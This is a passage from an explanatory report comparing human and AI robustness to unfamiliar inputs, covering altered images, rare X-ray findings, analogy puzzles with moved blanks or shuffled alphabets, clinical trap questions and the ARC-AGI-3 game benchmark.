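A case can also be far from anything in the training data and still have an answer that follows from that data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a repeating pattern whose training data covered about three-fifths of one cycle. A learner who had worked out the rule could answer exactly 56% of one set of test points beyond the data, because those points matched points in the part of the cycle the learner had already seen. A detector that measured only distance from the training data rejected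 all of them.

Whether a case is new also depends on how someone describes it. Huber and colleagues showed 48 children photographs in which up to 35% of the pixels had been changed to black or white. Few of the children are likely to have seen such pictures before, but most had probably looked at things through falling snow. Even among the four- to six-year-olds, accuracy fell by about the same proportion as it did among adults, though only three adults took part. So people can cope with some kinds of unusual input without long experience of them.

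### Rare in experience

If we judge a case by how often a person has met others of its kind, a new example isn't automatically out of distribution. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026), for example, reviews evidence that people are better at recognising faces from the racial and age groups they know best. People of Asian descent who grew up in white European families recognised white faces as well as Asian ones, or better. Adults tend to be worse at recognising children's faces than adults' faces, but teachers who work with children are not.

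Seeing faces from another age group doesn't improve recognition unless people practise telling individuals apart. Someone who passes hundreds of schoolchildren every day without learning who they are may still be poor at recognising them, so the number of faces a person has seen doesn't show whether they have had this practice.

Pilots are another difficult case because they rarely have an engine failure on take-off in real flights but practise it repeatedly in simulators. If we counted only real flights as experience, we couldn't explain why the pilots in Casner's study did better when the emergency matched their training.

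Rarity can also mislead a tester who compares learners at different stages. Guy and colleagues trained 1,224 networks, each on anywhere from a couple to hundreds of thousands of upright photographs of white adults. They scored how well each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With roughly ten to a hundred training images, the networks scored 0.07 higher on white faces than on Asian ones. With tens of thousands, the gap was 0.175. The gap grew because the extra training improved performance greatly on white faces and only slightly on Asian ones.

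### Breaking a regularity

Almost every face a person sees has its eyes above its mouth. An upside-down face contains the same visual detail but breaks this pattern. In *Extensive Visual Training in Adulthood Reduces an Implicit Neural Marker* (Hagen, Laguesse and Rossion, 2024), people saw a face for less than half a second, then tried to pick it out from four faces seen from another angle. They chose correctly 87% of the time with upright faces and 70% with upside-down ones. Chance accuracy was 25%.

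Turning a face upside down usually impairs recognition more than turning other objects upside down. According to *Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans*, recognition falls by about 25% for faces and 10% for other objects. The usual explanation is that people recognise faces by the spacing of their features as well as by the features themselves, and that they judge this spacing much better when the face is upright.

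People have to learn a regularity before breaking it can affect them. *Testing the own-age bias in face recognition among younger and older adults* describes experiments in which people became familiar with sets of checkerboards. Turning the boards upside down made them harder to recognise only if they shared a common layout. Similarly, scrambling chess positions most impairs the performance of players who know how pieces usually stand.

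### A video game with its meanings removed

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on such regularities in a game they had never played. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The researchers told people to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but didn't explain the goal. They made versions of the game that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

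| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled, and every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
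| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the reversed version, the monster and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like dangers. People took 4.3 minutes longer than in the original. But they had also taken 2.5 minutes longer than in the original when plain blocks hid what everything was. The remaining 1.8 minutes are a better estimate of the harm from misleading appearances rather than missing information.

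The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because many people gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep players going.

Breaking the most dependable regularities didn't slow players down the most. Gravity has pulled downwards throughout every player's life, but when the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, people still finished in about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect. Players could presumably see what had changed after a few moves, and everything else on the screen still made sense. This definition can therefore identify a change as unfamiliar before anyone takes the test, but it can't predict how much the change will hurt performance.

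Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learned by trial and error, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Changing the look of the smaller game raised the average number of key presses people needed from about 3,000 to 6,500. The program needed about 4 million actions for either version. Its similar results are little evidence of flexibility, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or monsters for the change to disrupt. Even in the altered game, it needed about 600 times as many actions as people did.

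In one simple game, prior knowledge made people do worse than a player without it. The game had a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. The thirty people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A measured drop in performance

Another approach is to let people's results decide what is unfamiliar. In 2026 a group of vision researchers used this approach to compare people with 31 image-recognition models. They objected to defining unfamiliarity by a model's training data, or by the settings of the software that distorts an image, since a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise have no common scale. Instead, they scored each distortion by how far it reduced people's accuracy:

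score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on clean images) ÷ standard deviation on clean images

The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. It gives more weight to changes near 100%, because a fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, while a fall from 60% to 58% barely changes it. Dividing the drop in logit by the standard deviation then shows how large the drop is compared with the ordinary spread of scores on clean images.

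Suppose people's accuracy falls from 95% on clean images to 75% on blurred ones, and the logit scores on clean images have a standard deviation of 0.5. The logits of those accuracies are 2.94 and 1.10, so the score is (1.10 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5, or about −3.7.

The researchers applied this to 65 conditions, including different strengths of noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation. The conditions fell into four regimes.

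| Regime | People's performance |
|---|---|
| Reference | Within the normal range for clean or lightly altered images |
| Near | Moderately lower |
| Far | Lower still, with the rate of decline depending on the type of distortion |
| Extreme | At about the level of guessing, because too little of the image remains |

The comparison between people and models excluded the extreme regime because errors from guessing reveal little about how anyone recognises an image.

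They then asked whether people and models got the same images wrong. Two people who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and perfect agreement, their error consistency is 0.5. They also measured whether two viewers who both got an image wrong gave the same wrong answer.

No model's errors matched people's errors as closely as people's errors matched each other's. The models' ranking also depended on the regime. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people. Among models trained on images alone, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers in the near regime but less human-like ones in the far regime, a difference that a single average over all distortions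 would have hidden.

The models included VGG, from 2014, and CLIP, from 2021, so the results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do. The results also measure resemblance to people, which is different from robustness because a model could make fewer mistakes than people and still make different ones.

### Hard is not the same as unfamiliar

A measured drop in performance can come from difficulty alone. Faint images are familiar, since everyone has tried to see things at dusk or in fog, but when the researchers reduced the contrast to 1%, people did no better than guessing. Under this definition, a drop to chance puts those images as far out of distribution as possible, even though people have seen faint images before.

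People rarely see a truck or an elephant on its side, but rotating images of them by 90 degrees did not significantly reduce people's accuracy at the study's strict 1% threshold. The effect would have passed the more common 5% threshold, so accuracy may have dropped slightly.

Practice can help separate the two. Hagen and colleagues trained their participants for about 16 hours over two weeks to tell 30 upside-down faces apart, then tested them on new faces. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on upside-down faces, but only from 87% to 88% on upright ones. The small gain on upright faces suggests that people hadn't simply become better at taking the test. The gap between upright and upside-down faces shrank by more than half, so lack of practice must have caused much of it.

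This check isn't perfect, because people can also get better at reading faint images, though practice can't recover detail the image no longer contains.

### What evolution and schooling add

Evolution may give people some knowledge before they have any experience. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023), in *The development of upright face perception*, tested Claudio, a 42-year-old man with a joint condition that leaves his head tilted back by almost 180 degrees. Like everyone else, he has mostly seen upright faces, but his own face is upside down. He should be better with upright faces if only experience matters, and better with upside-down ones if all that matters is an evolved tendency to process faces aligned with one's own.

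| Task | Faces | 22 other people | Claudio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a face | Upright | 89.5% | 74.7% |
| Finding a face | Upside down | 57.6% | 74.3% |
| Matching identities | Upright | 82.5% | 61.0% |
| Matching identities | Upside down | 63.6% | 67.5% |

Claudio did about equally well with upright and inverted faces, and Duchaine and colleagues conclude that evolution and experience both contribute. Guy and colleagues cite his case as evidence that experience can reverse the usual advantage for upright faces, but they seem to have misread it. Claudio had seen more upright faces, so experience alone would have made him better with those. Their own networks do show that experience can produce that advantage without evolution, at least in a machine. One man's results can't show how much evolution and experience each contribute in other people.

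Early abilities are not necessarily innate. Dubey and colleagues note that from about two months old, babies seem to expect objects to hold together, and that the knowledge children acquire earliest also mattered most in the video game they studied. But a two-month-old may have been awake for several hundred hours, and could have learned this expectation in that time.

Machines also have assumptions that don't come from their training data. The program in Dubey and colleagues' experiment was largely unaffected by the loss of most visual cues, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar objects no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its convolutional network was built to treat similar-looking things alike. Its designers supplied that assumption, much as evolution may have supplied some of ours.

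Schooling prepares people for cases they have never met. A student pilot can learn how to recover from a stall before leaving the ground, and a rule of arithmetic covers endless new sums. Schooling also creates habits that can interfere with a new task, as when German students turned easy counts back into difficult probabilities. Language models learn from textbooks too, far more of them than anyone could read, so like people, they have a rich background beyond examples.

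### Choosing a definition

The definition "never met before" is best for tests of whether someone could be recalling an answer, such as tests that use invented terms. The case has to be new to every person and model tested.

Rarity works as a measure where good records exist. Gobet and Simon could use chess games to estimate how often a king stands in a given area, and airlines can count a pilot's practice sessions. Rarity works poorly for ordinary vision or conversation, where nobody has kept such records.

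For experts facing changed conditions, the best definition of "out of distribution" is usually that the task breaks a regularity they are used to. A tester can name the regularity in advance, such as where chess pieces usually stand, and then check whether it holds in the new task. The tester can do the same for a model if its training data are available.

Defining unfamiliarity by a measured drop in people's scores is best for comparing human and model errors at the same level of human difficulty. It can't settle whether people are brittle, because it counts a change as unfamiliar only if their scores fall. It would also leave out some of the clearest machine failures, such as Llama's mistake over the reordered list of suits, because the new order presumably makes no difference to people.

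## Who loses more when images are altered, people or machines?

Machines used to lose far more accuracy than people when images were altered, but the best now match or beat people on most kinds of distorted photograph. Their accuracy still tends to vary more than people's across kinds of distortion, and they often fail on different images than people do.

### Twelve distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three leading image-recognition networks on the same photographs, distorted in twelve ways that included added noise, blurring and rotation. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. They gave 82,880 answers in all.

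People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on all the other distortions, by a little with low contrast and by a lot with noise, blur or rotation. When the noise was strong, one network labelled almost every image a bottle, while people spread their answers over all the categories.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. These networks beat people on the distortions they were trained on, but the improvement rarely extended to other distortions. A network trained on images sprinkled with black and white pixels did little better than guessing on images with another kind of noise, though the two kinds look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight distortions at once were only 11% to 14% accurate on a type of noise left out of their training, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on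 that noise.

People had presumably never seen many of these distortions either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival.

*The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap with pictures of tools. None of the 17 visual changes substantially impaired people, but almost all of them impaired the performance of nearly all of the six popular networks tested.

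### Larger training sets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Some of the newer models had learned from hundreds of millions of images instead of about one million. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
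| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, larger training set | 940 million | 67.7% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L, larger training set | 14 million | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

The image-recognition models ViT-L and Noisy Student both beat people on average, Noisy Student by a large margin. The best models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets of altered images. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The size of a model's training set mattered more than the design of its network.

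But a larger training set may contain more of the distortions used in the test. Photographs on the web are often blurred or faded, so a model trained on millions of them may recognise blurred objects because its training included similar images.

### Distortions rare even on the web

To rule this out, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, created six distortions that should be very rare even among images from the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each another picture of a similar colour. Another breaks the photograph into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

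The best model and the best person did about equally well on three of the distortions, although people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. The best model did much better than the best person on the other three, which covered the photograph with stickers or geometric shapes or changed its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

This doesn't show that a typical model is as robust as a typical person. People still beat most of the models on the tiled images, for example. Many of the models had also trained on other photographs from the same collection, so only the distortions were unfamiliar. But the researchers had chosen distortions that existing models found hard, which probably favoured people.

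### Objects in unusual poses

Blur and noise mostly preserve an object's overall shape, but rotating the object changes the whole image. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, made images of 51 kinds of object, such as folding chairs and lawn mowers, both upright and at odd angles. People and models chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

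| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with unlimited time lost no accuracy when the images were rotated, while the five networks lost about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing. These figures probably exaggerate the usual gap between people and networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because another network had labelled them wrongly, and offered its wrong answer as the alternative. The five networks scored 54.2% on those images. They scored 80.0% on the rest, which the other network had recognised, but that is still a loss of about 20 points.

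Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because its training included more rotated objects or because it could make better use of the two labels. A later result suggests training matters. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and models had to pick the odd one out among objects shown from different angles. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model trained on many views of the same scenes scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9. The network that handles the model's first stage of processing, which was trained on single images, scored 28.5 by itself.

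### How long should people be allowed to look?

A tester can make people look as brittle as the networks by showing them each image for only 40 milliseconds. Viewing time mattered most for the unusual poses. A limit of 150 milliseconds did not affect people's accuracy with upright objects but lowered it by about 10 points with rotated ones.

The networks process an image in a single pass, whereas signals in the human brain also travel back to earlier stages, and a person with more time can look at several parts of the image. Geirhos and colleagues limited this extra processing in both of their studies by showing people each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. This allows a fair comparison between a network and the first moments of human vision, but it understates what people can do. The 2021 result therefore shows that the best models had overtaken people who saw each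 image only briefly.

Haste is a less likely explanation for the results on the six newer distortions. People had 2.5 seconds to view those images, and in the study of unusual poses they took only two seconds on average when they had no time limit.

### Newer models

The leading models of late 2026 have mostly been given other visual tests. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) used images that contradict common sense. Three small open models scored 35% to 37% on these images, compared with about 80% on ordinary ones. People scored 96% on the images that contradict common sense, so they lost at most four points.

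Stronger models also make visual mistakes that people rarely make. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and people scored 96.1% on tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly. But the test has no easier version on which the models did well, so their low scores show a missing skill, not necessarily a brittle one.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

Most people are experts at recognising chairs and dogs, but reading X-rays takes years of training. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz argued in 2019 that people in his profession would remain relevant because they know the "long tail" of uncommon diseases. An algorithm might have too few examples of these diseases to learn from.

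Agarwal, Huang and colleagues tested this idea in *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail* with 227 radiologists and 324 cases. The radiologists, working without AI, estimated the probability of 79 possible findings. The researchers compared the radiologists with CheXzero, an algorithm trained on 377,110 X-rays paired with written reports.

A panel of chest specialists provided the reference answers as probabilities. To score a radiologist or algorithm, the researchers took pairs of patients whom the panel had rated differently and counted how often the radiologist or algorithm ranked them in the same order as the panel. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect agreement would score 1. The radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero scored 0.67.

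CheXzero did better than the radiologists on common, less common and rare findings. The radiologists' scores fell as findings became rarer, and on the rarest third they did only slightly better than guessing. CheXzero's scores depended much less on how common a finding was. An older algorithm, CheXpert, scored 0.72 on the 12 findings it could assess. If it had guessed on the other 67, its overall average would have been below 0.54, worse than the radiologists'.

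The evidence on the rarest findings is weaker than these scores suggest. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel judged no patient more likely than not to have the finding. There, the test measured how well people and algorithms ranked patients by faint suspicions, and a radiologist who sensibly rated every patient near zero had little chance to show skill. The study therefore counts against the idea that radiologists have an advantage in rare cases, but it doesn't show that they miss rare diseases that are plainly visible.

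### A gorilla in a lung scan

Experts can miss something plainly visible when they are looking for something else. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. In the last scan they hid a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* reports that 83% of the radiologists didn't see it.

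Each scan was a stack of images, and the gorilla faded in and out over five of them. The radiologists scrolled past it more than four times on average, and all of them saw it when the researchers showed it to them afterwards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it. Wolfe said in a statement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that they missed it because they were looking for cancer nodules, not gorillas.

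Expertise didn't cause the radiologists to miss the gorilla. Drew also tested 25 people with no medical training, and all of them missed it, according to National Geographic. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, but the difference could be chance.

The gorilla exposed a human blind spot, but it is weak evidence of brittleness because nothing suggests that it made the radiologists worse at finding nodules. A program built only to mark nodules couldn't have reported a gorilla either. Missing a medically important finding is more serious. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of this kind of blindness in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was a relevant finding, such as a large breast mass.

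### Changes designed to mislead networks

Researchers can alter a photograph of an elephant so slightly that people still see an elephant while a neural network labels it a clock. People seemed immune to such changes, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a small effect on people too.

In one experiment, researchers showed 389 people pairs of nearly identical photographs, having altered each photograph to push neural networks towards a different wrong label. People chose, without a time limit, which of the two looked more like a cat, for example, even if both showed an omelette. With the smallest changes, they chose the picture altered towards that label 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

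The shift from chance was therefore about 2 points for people and 35 for the network. Larger changes influenced people more, but the average shift across all sizes was still only about 5 to 7 points. People also had to choose between two odd options. When they were asked what an altered photograph showed, they made relatively few mistakes.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reports that people agreed only weakly with networks on misleading images, and that this agreement fell almost to chance under stricter controls. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and several kinds of control, so the effect they found on people is probably real, but it is tiny compared with the effect on networks.

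### Size of the drop

On distorted photographs, the best models no longer lose more accuracy than people do. But most of the models tested in 2024 lost far more accuracy than people when objects were in unusual poses. Networks are also much more vulnerable than people to changes designed to mislead networks.

An average can also hide uneven performance. Xu, Dickens and colleagues reanalysed the photographs from the Geirhos experiments in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), using a scale based on how hard people found them. People's accuracy varied less across distortions than the models' did. Accuracy on blurred images is therefore a poorer guide to accuracy on noisy ones for a model than for a person.

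The X-ray study shows a similar contrast. CheXzero's scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.94 across the 79 findings, while the radiologists' ranged only from 0.52 to 0.72. This may be partly because the researchers averaged many radiologists' scores but tested only one version of CheXzero.

### Kind of error

Models have become more accurate, but their mistakes have not reliably become more like people's. In the 2021 study, CLIP's errors matched people's most closely, with an error consistency of 0.28 (0 is the overlap expected by chance). Noisy Student, the most accurate model, scored 0.17, about the same as AlexNet, which was roughly half as accurate. Li, Klein and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 with newer models, much the same range as before.

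On the five sets of images where people still outperformed models in 2021, however, more accurate models did make more human-like errors. Xu and colleagues also found that some mild distortions led people and models to the same wrong answer.

Giving people less time didn't make their errors match those of the networks. People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the five networks but failed on different images. All five networks chose "matchstick" for a stretcher that most people recognised, and all five recognised a jellyfish that most people mistook for a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, but they base this on a handful of examples.

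The networks' errors were much more like one another's than like people's. A second network is therefore likely to miss many of the same images as the first, so a person may be a better check. But people can't easily guess which images a network will miss. Mueller and colleagues found that people's expectations of where a network would fail matched human errors better than the network's actual errors.

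## Who loses more when reasoning problems and games are altered?

Language models lost more than people in most of the direct comparisons, but those comparisons tested models from 2022 to early 2024. Two gaps have since closed or narrowed a lot. By January 2026, the best models did as well as physicians on clinical questions written to trick them. By November, they earned most of the points on unfamiliar games they had failed at in March. Models still make occasional mistakes on very easy questions, and it isn't clear how much more consistent people would be.

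Comparing how far people's and a model's scores drop when a task is altered requires testing both on the familiar and the altered version. Many studies lack at least one of these four scores.

### Number puzzles with the blank moved

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) collected all four scores for digit matrices. A digit matrix is a grid of numbers with one missing, which the solver works out from the pattern in the rows and columns. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6.

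The blank is usually at the bottom right. One altered version allowed it to be anywhere, and another replaced the digits with symbols. Both are surface changes. The researchers tested the June 2023 releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with 301 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version of the problems.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
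| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models beat people on the original puzzles, but when the blank moved, the models lost about 33 points and people lost nothing. GPT-4 could find the blank. When the researchers asked for its position in a simple matrix, GPT-4 was right all nine times. Two later versions of GPT-4, the last from January 2024, were no more accurate.

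One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue text can treat a blank at the end as the next thing to write, but must use the text that follows a blank in the middle. How large a change looks to people was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. Replacing every digit with a symbol alters far more of the puzzle than moving one blank, yet it lowered scores by only about two points.

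Lewis and Mitchell also gave 245 people and GPT-4 a short story and asked which of two other stories was the better analogy. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order.

### Analogies in invented alphabets

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string analogy. In these puzzles, abcd might become abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm.

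Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that the ability to reason by analogy shouldn't depend on the usual alphabet. They gave people and GPT-3 problems in a shuffled alphabet. Its sixth to tenth letters are b, f, z, t and n, and the letters p, d, i, c and s come in that order near the end. So if bfzt becomes bfzn, pdic should become pdis. GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on all but one type of problem.

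Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger test, with 263 people and three models: GPT-3 from late 2022, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others from symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every kind of alphabet. The models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols.

Other problems added one or more twists, such as reversing the string or doubling its letters. The table shows average accuracy across all alphabets, including the normal one.

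| Added twists | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

One twist cut people's accuracy by more than half. With one twist, people did much worse on symbols than on letters, so they handled unfamiliar alphabets well only when the problem was otherwise easy. GPT-3's score of 33.3% is slightly too high because it leaves out symbol problems with a twist, which the researchers tested after they had lost access to the model.

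Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models had failed at counting, not at analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, so that bfzt in the example above becomes 6, 7, 8, 9. Language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list.

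To test this, they gave Hodel and West's alphabet to 196 people and to a January 2024 version of GPT-4. People did better than GPT-4 on its own, but GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used mainly to look up the letters' positions. Of GPT-4's errors, 46% followed a sensible alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

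Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter. It only requires knowing what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, and GPT-4 seemed able to apply both terms. When they asked it directly about letters that had moved, it gave the correct next letter every time and the correct previous letter 97% of the time.

This is a good reply for problems that move one step along the alphabet. Counting may explain more of the trouble with two-step problems, which Webb and colleagues also used. But they told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it couldn't use code, whereas it usually reasoned at length first when it could. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the reasoning rather than from better counting.

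Webb and colleagues are right that failing an altered problem doesn't prove a model can't reason by analogy. But a model can be brittle no matter why it fails, and the models in Lewis and Mitchell's test lost more than people did on the simple problems. GPT-4 with code is better thought of as a different, less brittle system, much as a person with pencil and paper can do sums they can't do in their head.

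The dispute is mainly about models that had to answer immediately, but current models commonly reason first and can run code. Results varied between models even in 2024. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related test with strings of symbols in which Claude 3 matched people and two other models did not.

### Clinical questions with a trap

Strong chess players can miss a better move because a familiar one comes to mind first. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, tried to cause the same error in language models. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions (mARC-QA) in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each suggesting a familiar response that is wrong in the circumstances.

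In one question, a patient who takes a blood thinner has become less alert. Blood thinners make bleeding more likely, so the familiar response is to order a CT scan of the head to look for bleeding in the brain. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more clinical information. OpenAI's GPT-4o got the question wrong, on the grounds that the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording might indicate a bleed.

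In another question, the obvious response to a doubtful blood pressure reading is to measure it again, but it rules out the usual places on the body. OpenAI's o1 chose the forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this purpose.

The questions were meant to test flexibility, not specialist knowledge. The researchers kept a question only if most of a three-physician panel thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians then took the test with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. The best models from around the end of 2024 did significantly worse: DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%.

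That gap closed within about a year. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to newer models and compared their scores with those of the same physicians. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. There was no statistically significant difference between the physicians and Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok-4-Fast.

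The human average is uncertain because it comes from only five physicians, and its 95% confidence interval is 55% to 75%. Claude may therefore be better than a typical physician at these questions or only about as good. The questions are also public, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less prone to fixation than people. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36%, while Claude was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%.

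This is weak evidence, because choosing questions that the physicians missed guarantees that they will do badly, as Claude would on questions chosen because it missed them. DeepSeek-R1's results are more informative. It scored 51% on those 20 questions and 52% on the whole test, so the questions that gave physicians the most trouble were about as hard for it as the others. People and models therefore seem to be misled by different questions, just as they misread different images.

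Unlike the chess experiments, which included trap-free positions, the test has no harmless versions of its clinical questions, so nobody can tell how many of the physicians' mistakes came from the traps. Kim and colleagues note that 66% is typical of physicians' scores on specialist exams. If that comparison is fair, the traps lowered the physicians' scores only a little. The 2024 models scored far lower than they did on ordinary medical questions.

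Bedi and colleagues did use matched versions. They replaced the correct option in ordinary medical questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives the losses on the 68 questions that remained suitable after this change.

| Model | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
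|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2 |

The two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. People would probably lose some points too, since they could no longer rely on recognising the right answer. We would need a human score to tell how much of the models' loss is unusual.

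Newer models still have this problem on some tests. *MedEinst* (2026), a diagnosis test built from altered cases, found that leading models did well on ordinary cases but were still highly prone to statistical shortcuts. Matching physicians on 100 questions therefore doesn't show that models have caught up with them on altered clinical problems in general.

### Games nobody has played before

Programs built for a single game can be brittle even when they play it very well. One small chess network had a much lower rating in Chess960 than in ordinary chess, and Go programs far stronger than any human player have lost to strange play that would not fool a human.

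General-purpose models face a different test in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 new turn-based video games played on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, so players have to rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide.

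The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level. This rule guarantees the 100% figure, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game. Many of the games were solved by six or more people, but plenty of attempts failed.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, compared with a human baseline:

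level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ the model's actions)²

The foundation sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who completed it. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes more than five times as many has to stop. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but can't score more than 100% overall. Later levels count for more because they build on what the player learned earlier.

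At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The first level of a five-level game counts for one-fifteenth of that game's score. A model would therefore get about the same result as Opus if it matched the human baseline on the first level of four of the 55 test games and scored nothing on the rest.

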